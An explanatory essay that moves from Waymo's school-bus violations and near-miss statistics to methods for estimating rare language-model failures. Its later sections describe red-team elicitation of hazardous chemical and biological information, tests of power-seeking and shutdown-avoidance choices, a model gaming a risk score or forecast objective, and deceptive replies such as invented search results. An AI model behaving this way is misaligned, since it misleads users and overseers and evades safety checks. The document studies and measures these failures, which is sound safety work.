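American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Drivers must then stop, usually in both directions, because a child may cross the road. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation that October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that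 similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

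Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district sent the company a letter listing 19 incidents. Quartz reports that five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that its software updates would solve the problem. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children were using the buses, and Waymo refused.

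Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, as requested, and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient when it announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

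The incidents continued. CBS News quotes the district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. By mid-January the district's count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix could not have prevented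 the assistant's error, because it changed how the car weighed blocking traffic against waiting.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the November 2025 fix. The query can lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing. Waymo told reporters that its cars now behaved much better around school buses and that it had received no citations since March.

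NHTSA's finding shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not that the cars became more likely to pass a bus. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year of later driving to examine. The fleet had also grown. Waymo's published totals rose by 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or about 3.9 million a week, nearly double the rate of the previous October. Violations could therefore have risen even if each encounter with a bus had become safer.

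### A violation rate needs a count of encounters

The crash figures barely reflect any of this, because most illegal passes harm nobody. Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses a week for 40 weeks and illegally passes every one, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child. The fleet would commit 4,000 violations and cause an expected 0.4 collisions, so it would have a 67% chance of finishing the year without a collision.

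The useful measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car passes illegally. Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be 1.5% of encounters if Waymo's cars met 100 stopped buses a week there, and 15% if they met ten. The recall report doesn't include the number of encounters. A fair comparison would also need the same figure for human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too. Waymo's safety board looked at data on human violations before deciding on the recall, but the report doesn't include that data.

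Crash rates also respond too slowly for anyone to judge a single software release by them. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.2 deaths over that distance. A release that doubled the risk of death would probably have caused no deaths before the next release replaced it. The 271.3 million miles cover many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the current version than the same distance driven on that version alone would be.

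One software fault can affect every car in the fleet, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the school bus rule doesn't spread to other drivers. A strong overall safety record is therefore little help in judging a new fault, though companies tend to cite it. Waymo began its statement about the recall, quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), by expressing pride in its safety record.

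### Two ways to measure a close call

Traffic researchers have looked for faster evidence than crashes since the 1960s by counting *near misses*, events that come close to serious harm without causing it. *Time to collision* is how long two road users have until they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. When one follows the other, it is

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

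If a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. If the car behind is not gaining on the one ahead, the time is infinite. Researchers usually record the lowest value during an encounter.

When two road users' paths cross, *post-encroachment time* is the time between the first leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it. If a child steps clear of a lane and a car drives through the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Unlike time to collision, it requires no assumption about what either road user would have done next.

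Neither measure would record most of the school bus violations. In one of the Austin incidents, the car briefly stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing the road, and cameras could have measured the gap between them. But when a car passes a stopped bus and no child is crossing, there is no gap to measure. A safety programme for school buses would have to count violations as well as near misses.

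### From near misses to crashes

Researchers can estimate a crash rate from near misses using *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. They choose a threshold, such as a post-encroachment time of 1 second, and measure how far each near miss falls below it. A gap of 0.7 seconds falls short by 0.3 seconds, while a crash, which has no gap, falls short by at least 1 second.

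One of the theory's main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, values beyond a strict enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. The chance that a near miss has a shortfall greater than *x* is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means that extreme shortfalls are relatively common, and a negative one means that there is a limit they can't exceed. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-x/\sigma}$, and σ is the mean shortfall.

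Suppose cars have 200 encounters per million miles with a gap under 1 second, and the shortfalls follow an exponential curve with a mean of 0.15 seconds. The estimated crash rate is

$$200 \times e^{-1/0.15} = 200 \times 0.00127 \approx 0.25 \text{ per million miles},$$

or one crash every four million miles. A researcher can calculate this without seeing a single crash.

The estimate depends heavily on the curve, because it extends far beyond most of the data. Only about seven of the 200 near misses would have a gap under half a second. Small changes in the curve give very different crash rates:

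| Mean shortfall (seconds) | Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

If the curve is exponential, one million miles of data would put the crash rate between about 0.09 and 0.57 per million miles at 95% confidence. Without the near misses, a similarly precise estimate would take about 17 million miles. But 200 near misses are too few to establish that the curve is exponential. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.07, so the data would be compatible with both of the last two rows of the table, whose crash rates differ by a factor of about 40.

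### Checking the estimates against real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They filmed traffic at signal-controlled intersections, measured post-encroachment times between vehicles on crossing paths, and estimated how many right-angle crashes to expect. At seven of the 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval around the number of crashes in police records.

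This is encouraging for estimates made without crash data, but five misses out of 12 is a lot. If the estimates had no error of their own, fewer than one should have fallen outside the interval. Songchitruksa and Tarko found that short observation periods made the estimates very uncertain, so some of the misses may reflect too little video rather than a flaw in the method. The test also covered only one type of crash between human drivers, so it is limited evidence for using the method on driverless cars.

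In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied the theory to data from test vehicles and found that the choice of near-miss measure strongly affected the result. A company that tried several measures and published the best result could make its cars look much safer than they are.

### When near misses and crashes have different causes

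The calculation assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is reasonable when a driver brakes late, since braking a little later would cause a collision, but much less so when a car doesn't detect a pedestrian at all. Suppose the fleet in the example has one such detection failure every five million miles, and it always causes a crash. These failures would add 0.2 crashes per million miles, nearly doubling the total, but leave the curve fitted to the near misses unchanged. A count of close games would likewise not have revealed KataGo's weakness to ring attacks.

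Safety managers have argued for decades about a similar assumption, that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion. Many companies inferred this from a 1931 estimate by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, that for every workplace accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In his 1969 analysis of about 1.75 million accidents, Frank Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check Heinrich's original data, and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

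Waymo's figures show why a fixed ratio is unsafe. Its cars had about 61 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death, while the human benchmark implies about 18. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes instead of the actual three. Here the ratio would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but it could also hide a fault that rarely causes minor crashes but often causes severe ones.

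Near-miss counts also depend on whether anyone detects the violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras could record no violations even if cars passed its buses every day. Waymo found the 22 September incident, which led to no citation, through its own monitoring. The lack of citations since March could therefore reflect a real improvement, but it could also reflect violations that nobody filmed or reported to the police. Crash counts are incomplete too. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

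Developers can also improve a near-miss score without making the car safer. If the score measures only how close a car gets to the vehicle in front, braking hard and early improves it but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The school bus fault arose in a similar way. Waymo's software put keeping out of the way of buses, which is normally good driving, ahead of waiting for children. A test of how often the cars blocked a bus might have rated this as an improvement.

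### How aviation uses near misses

Some of these objections don't apply to aviation's best-known reporting system, which uses near misses to find hazards instead of estimating a crash rate. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

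The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff describe unsafe events in confidential reports. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish the people who report, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, except in the case of crimes or accidents.

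NASA warns users that the reports are not a random sample and that their number can't show how common a problem is. A sudden rise may only mean people have become more willing to report. But a single detailed report can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign, and airports can fix these without knowing how many pilots they have misled. The system also doesn't rate airlines, so they have little reason to discourage reports to improve a score.

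In aviation too, near misses can have different causes from crashes, but the TWA crash had the same cause as the United near miss. This suggests that investigators should ask what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, and group near misses by cause before drawing conclusions about crashes. For driverless cars, the remote assistant's wrong answer and the fault in the August software would go in separate groups, even though both ended with a car passing a bus.

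Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where reports to a US database of suspected vaccine side effects helped identify heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Males aged 12 to 17 were the most affected, and the finding led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for them.

Recording near misses does little good if nobody acts on the records. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial plane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data to identify the danger before the crash but left the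 helicopter route in place.

Driverless cars could provide better data than volunteer reports, because their sensors record every trip. A regulator could require companies to report each encounter with a stopped school bus and what the car did, which would give a violation rate within weeks. US companies must currently report crashes, but IIHS notes that they don't have to report how many miles they drive.

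## Estimating chatbot failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester can easily ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, while nobody can repeat exactly the same traffic for a driverless car. Repetition shows how close the chatbot came to a failure that didn't happen. Researchers can use these measurements, much as traffic researchers use near misses, to estimate how often a model will fail among the billions of prompts it receives after release.

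### Repeating the same prompt

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. In the first round, each model answered each prompt three times at a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls how random the answers are. At zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher settings it picks unlikely words more often.

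In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. Since 14.4% of all answers were failures, the remaining pairs failed about 79% of the time on average. Most failures therefore came from a few prompts that failed almost every time, and three answers are plenty to find those.

In the second round, Broadwater collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some prompts that had not failed before now failed occasionally. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing all three of three trials, but only a 13% chance of passing all 100 of 100. Models sometimes refused a harmful request and then complied with the identical request. Some models failed up to twice as often as others with similar benchmark scores.

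Broadwater's conclusion that short tests systematically underestimate risk is only partly right. Collecting more answers per prompt raises the chance of seeing at least one failure from that prompt, but it doesn't change the expected share of answers that fail, so three answers per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. A tester who wants only that average would usually learn more from 22,500 different prompts than from 225 prompts asked 100 times each. Repeating prompts helps show which ones sometimes fail, and how often.

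Repeating requests can also change which model looks safer. When Angell and colleagues repeated each harmful request 10,000 times, the share on which the small model Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once rose from 1.6% to 74%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1.6% to 64%. Llama did better in short tests but fell behind after about 1,000 answers per request, so the safer choice depends partly on how many times people will ask.

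Different models often fail on the same prompts. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that 34 models made high-risk errors in an average of 12% of their answers to RadSaFE-200, a set of medical questions. But more than half of the models made such an error on 15 of the questions, and 33 made one on the worst question. If the set has 200 questions, as its name suggests, those 15 account for at least a third of the high-risk errors. A hospital that switched models would probably still have trouble with those questions. Giving the models reliable evidence with each question helped much more, cutting the average to 2.6%.

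### The worst of k answers

*Worst-of-k* is the score a model can expect if only the worst of its *k* answers to each question counts. OpenAI included it in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives the average scores, 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.32 for the older GPT-4o. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower.

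For questions with right and wrong answers, the calculation is short. If *c* of a model's 16 answers to a question are correct, then *k* random draws from those answers, with repeats allowed, are all correct with probability

$$\left(\frac{c}{16}\right)^k.$$

The worst-of-*k* score is the average, over all questions, of the chance that a model gets all *k* of its answers to a question right. How fast it falls as *k* grows depends on whether the errors come from hard questions or from chance. Suppose two models average 70%, but one is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of being right on every question. At *k* = 16, the first still scores 70% and the second scores 0.3%. In *CARM* (2026), a model's score on competition mathematics fell from 70.4% for single answers to 55.3% at *k* = 4 and 44.4% at *k* = 16, so it answered many questions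 reliably and a good number unreliably.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) found steeper drops in score on medical cases. With ten answers per case, the worst-of-ten score was about a third lower than the single-answer score for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and two thirds lower for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Claude 3.7 scored less than 0.1. This part of the test had only 60 cases, so the figures are rough.

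Newer results for the HealthBench family are mostly averages. HealthBench Professional uses questions from clinicians and, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), has 525 cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside that product, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. About a third of the cases came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, so the average includes difficult cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not give a worst-of-*k* score, so readers can't tell whether the worst answers improved as much as the typical ones.

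A chatbot can get a good worst-of-16 score and still have rare failures. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries, 16 tries have a 0.0016% chance of including one.

### Elicitation probability

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from prompts that never failed in the test. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given prompt produces a particular unwanted behaviour each time someone submits it. A tester who sees only safe answers can't distinguish a prompt with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a billion. But the first suggests a much greater risk that similar prompts will produce the behaviour.

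Measuring very low failure rates by prompting a chatbot over and over would take far too long. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply the ones for each word in a particular harmful sentence to get the probability of that sentence, without the model ever producing it. This is quick, but it misses every other way of saying the same thing, so it is only a proxy for the risk people care about.

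The tester then ranks the test prompts by elicitation probability. With 1,000 prompts, the tester can see roughly where the riskiest 1% and 0.1% begin. If people send 100,000 prompts after release, the riskiest of them will probably be near the start of the top 0.001%, which the test is too small to show directly.

### A straight line through the riskiest prompts

Extending a line through the raw probabilities would soon give values above 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability *p* into a score,

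$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, 0.37 for one half and 4.60 for 99%.

Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the share of prompts above a high score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. This is the ξ = 0 curve from the work on road crashes. If *S* is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for some constants *a* and *b*, with *a* negative,

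$$\ln S = a\psi + b.$$

The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds has *S* = 1/*n*. Putting this into the equation and solving for the score gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

which is a straight line against ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release, and convert the result back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

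Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts start at a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% start at one in 100,000. For simplicity, draw the line through just these two points:

| Riskiest share of prompts | Score where it starts | Probability where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% (measured) | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | −2.26 | about 1 in 15,000 |
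| 0.001% (forecast) | −2.08 | about 1 in 3,000 |

Each row adds 0.18 to the score, which multiplies the exponent of the probability by 5/6. The probability therefore rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, then to 10⁻⁴·¹⁷ and 10⁻³·⁴⁷. If hardly any prompt in a test had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the predicted failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1 in 3,000 tries.

Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the riskiest 0.1% really started at 2 in 100,000, the last row would be about 1 in 760, and if it started at 0.5 in 100,000, about 1 in 14,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the highest scores in any test depend partly on luck.

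The same line gives other useful figures. A developer can read off what share of prompts will exceed a chosen probability, such as one half. It is also possible to estimate the chance that at least one of *n* answers shows the behaviour, which is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

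### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to try to get hazardous information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make each forecast and compared it with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

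The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast a developer might not know whether the worst prompt fails once in a hundred tries or once in a billion. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

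The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A rival method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, was too low 72% of the time. This suggests that typical prompts are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

The main experiment measured only one fixed harmful sentence per substance, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that prompt would succeed more than half the time.

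Another experiment, without attackers, varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method. The advantage is small, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do with real tools.

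These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean running a billion prompts. They also assume that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it. The Go attackers adapted in this way, so a line fitted to ordinary games would not have predicted the failures involving large rings.

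### Why forecasts can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Part of the error is noise that affects every model in the same way, and with ten scores it usually makes the forecast too high. To draw the line, a tester has to decide how rare each score is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method assumes that one prompt in 1,001 exceeds the highest score and one in 100 exceeds the tenth highest. These shares are correct on average, but the line uses their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms instead puts the highest score at about one in 1,800 and the tenth highest at about one in 105. The method therefore treats the highest score as too common, which makes the scores seem to climb too fast.

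The forecast also assumes that the scores of very rare prompts climb in a straight line. If they climb more slowly, the forecast is too high, and if they climb faster, it is too low.

The most serious error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare type of prompt that causes failures. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a type that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The tester would then see the same scores as before and forecast a failure probability of 1 in 3,000 for the worst prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is at least 1 in 2. A better way of drawing the line wouldn't help, because the common prompts give no evidence that the rare type exists. The forecast is wrong even though the example meets the assumption that the test and real use share a distribution.

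Such errors also occur with prompts from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found 34%, possibly because they generated all the prompts about a substance from a single instruction, so those prompts may have been much more alike than the ones real users write. The WildChat result covers only one behaviour in one collection, but it still shows that developers shouldn't rely on the noise for a safety margin.

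### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the small set, measure the gap between the line and the highest scores in the large set, and train the model to reduce that gap. They then repeat the process with a new random split. If the rare type of prompt has unusually high scores, the training can bring those scores down towards the line.

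A model could also meet this training objective by becoming more dangerous, because raising the risk of ordinary prompts would lift the line to meet the worst ones. In one experiment, where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score.

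With that safeguard, training on the password task reduced the squared forecast error for unseen passwords by a factor of about 60, or roughly a factor of eight in the error itself. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simple maze with traps, the new method improved the agent's average and worst results more than ordinary training did. The two methods reduced the forecast error by about the same amount, and the new method reduced it more only when Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts.

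The gains on real prompts were smaller. The first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the error itself fell by less than half. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training.

Training against any risk score may also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of each reply, so a trained model might have started leaking the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

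The method needs many examples of the rare prompts during training. A developer who already has those examples can test the model on them directly instead of forecasting. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful for making repeated forecasts from small tests, for instance each time a developer gives a model new tasks. They have tried it only on models with up to eight billion parameters, and it cannot forecast a type of failure that nobody has thought to include.

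### Importance sampling

The forecasts depend on the elicitation probability of each test prompt. Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out most of the ways an answer can be harmful, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, collect answers from the copy, and correct the estimate for the alteration.

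Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the copy does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From *k* answers by the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If each of these is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the real model, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The real model's estimated failure rate is then (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we asked the real model 500 times instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

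In practice the ratio differs from answer to answer, and a few answers with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. The copy therefore has to resemble the real model closely while still failing often. Angell and colleagues used a program to search for the alteration that gives the steadiest estimates. The results broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for factual errors and flattery, though each was tested with only 20 questions.

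Angell and colleagues used the lower-compute estimates to study how the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability by several powers of ten. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. The result of a safety test that uses only one wording of each request may therefore depend as much on the wording chosen as on the model's safety.

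They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This version of the problem was easy because they split the wordings at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

Making the altered copy requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models. An AI judge decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the true rate falls. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, ordinary sampling would give a rate of about 1 in 1,000 even for a perfectly safe model, and such errors also affect importance sampling estimates. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. A few hundred samples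 will probably miss any kind of harmful answer that the copy hardly ever gives.

### Nested thresholds

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events with a method called RARETRAP, which divides one very unlikely event into a series of steps that are each fairly likely. The method works on commercial models because the tester only needs to send prompts and read the replies, without access to the model's internals. The experiments measured wasteful behaviour, in the form of extremely long or endlessly repetitive replies, rather than harmful content.

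For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the aim was to estimate how often a random prompt leads to a reply of at least 20,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The calculation went as follows:

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, discarding any change that took the reply below 878 tokens. This gave a new set of 1,000 prompts that all passed the first threshold. The longest 10% of these replies had at least 1,719 tokens.
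3. They did the same again from 1,719 tokens, and the next threshold was 8,118.
4. In the set of prompts that passed 8,118 tokens, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000.

The probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of the steps, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies. The same number of random prompts would produce about one reply of that length, which is too few for a useful estimate. The last set also contains hundreds of examples that developers can study and use in training.

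To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four settings where ordinary sampling could also produce an estimate. In each setting, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events, for which nobody has made this comparison. They also note that the estimate can be biased when many replies have the same score.

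On the same random prompts, the ten openly available models had estimated chances of an overlong reply ranging from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which went past 20,000 tokens every time. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting did so about 1.3% of the time, and in most of those cases it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Its rate was about 40 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the comparison is unfair because the models ran at different settings and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts before Claude could answer them.

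These probabilities apply to randomly chosen prompts, not to real use. A random procedure picks each 40-token prompt with the help of a second, usually smaller, model, and few users would write anything like these prompts. Changing the second model changes the mix of prompts and can greatly change the result. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an overlong reply was 54.5% with one source of random prompts and 0.93% with another.

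Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates only to compare models on the same prompts. A little evidence suggests that such comparisons are reliable. When they tested two of the newer models on prompts from two sources, the models ranked in the same order for length and for repetition with both sources, even though the estimates differed between sources by as much as a factor of 56.

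The method also needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure. Length works well because a reply must pass 8,118 tokens before it can reach 20,000. If a model answers a dangerous request either fully or not at all, there are no intermediate thresholds to measure. Similarly, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian without having had any near misses beforehand. Even with a graded score, estimating how often ordinary users would encounter the failure requires prompts from real conversations.

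## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

OpenAI now forecasts how a new model will behave by having it answer logged messages that people sent to an earlier model. It calls this *deployment simulation*. The messages are a random sample of ordinary use, so the share of bad replies directly estimates *prevalence*, or how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### How the replay works

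Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing names and account details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
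4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, fix its wording, and have another model apply it to every reply. If the grader flags 24 of 200,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

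### How close the forecasts came

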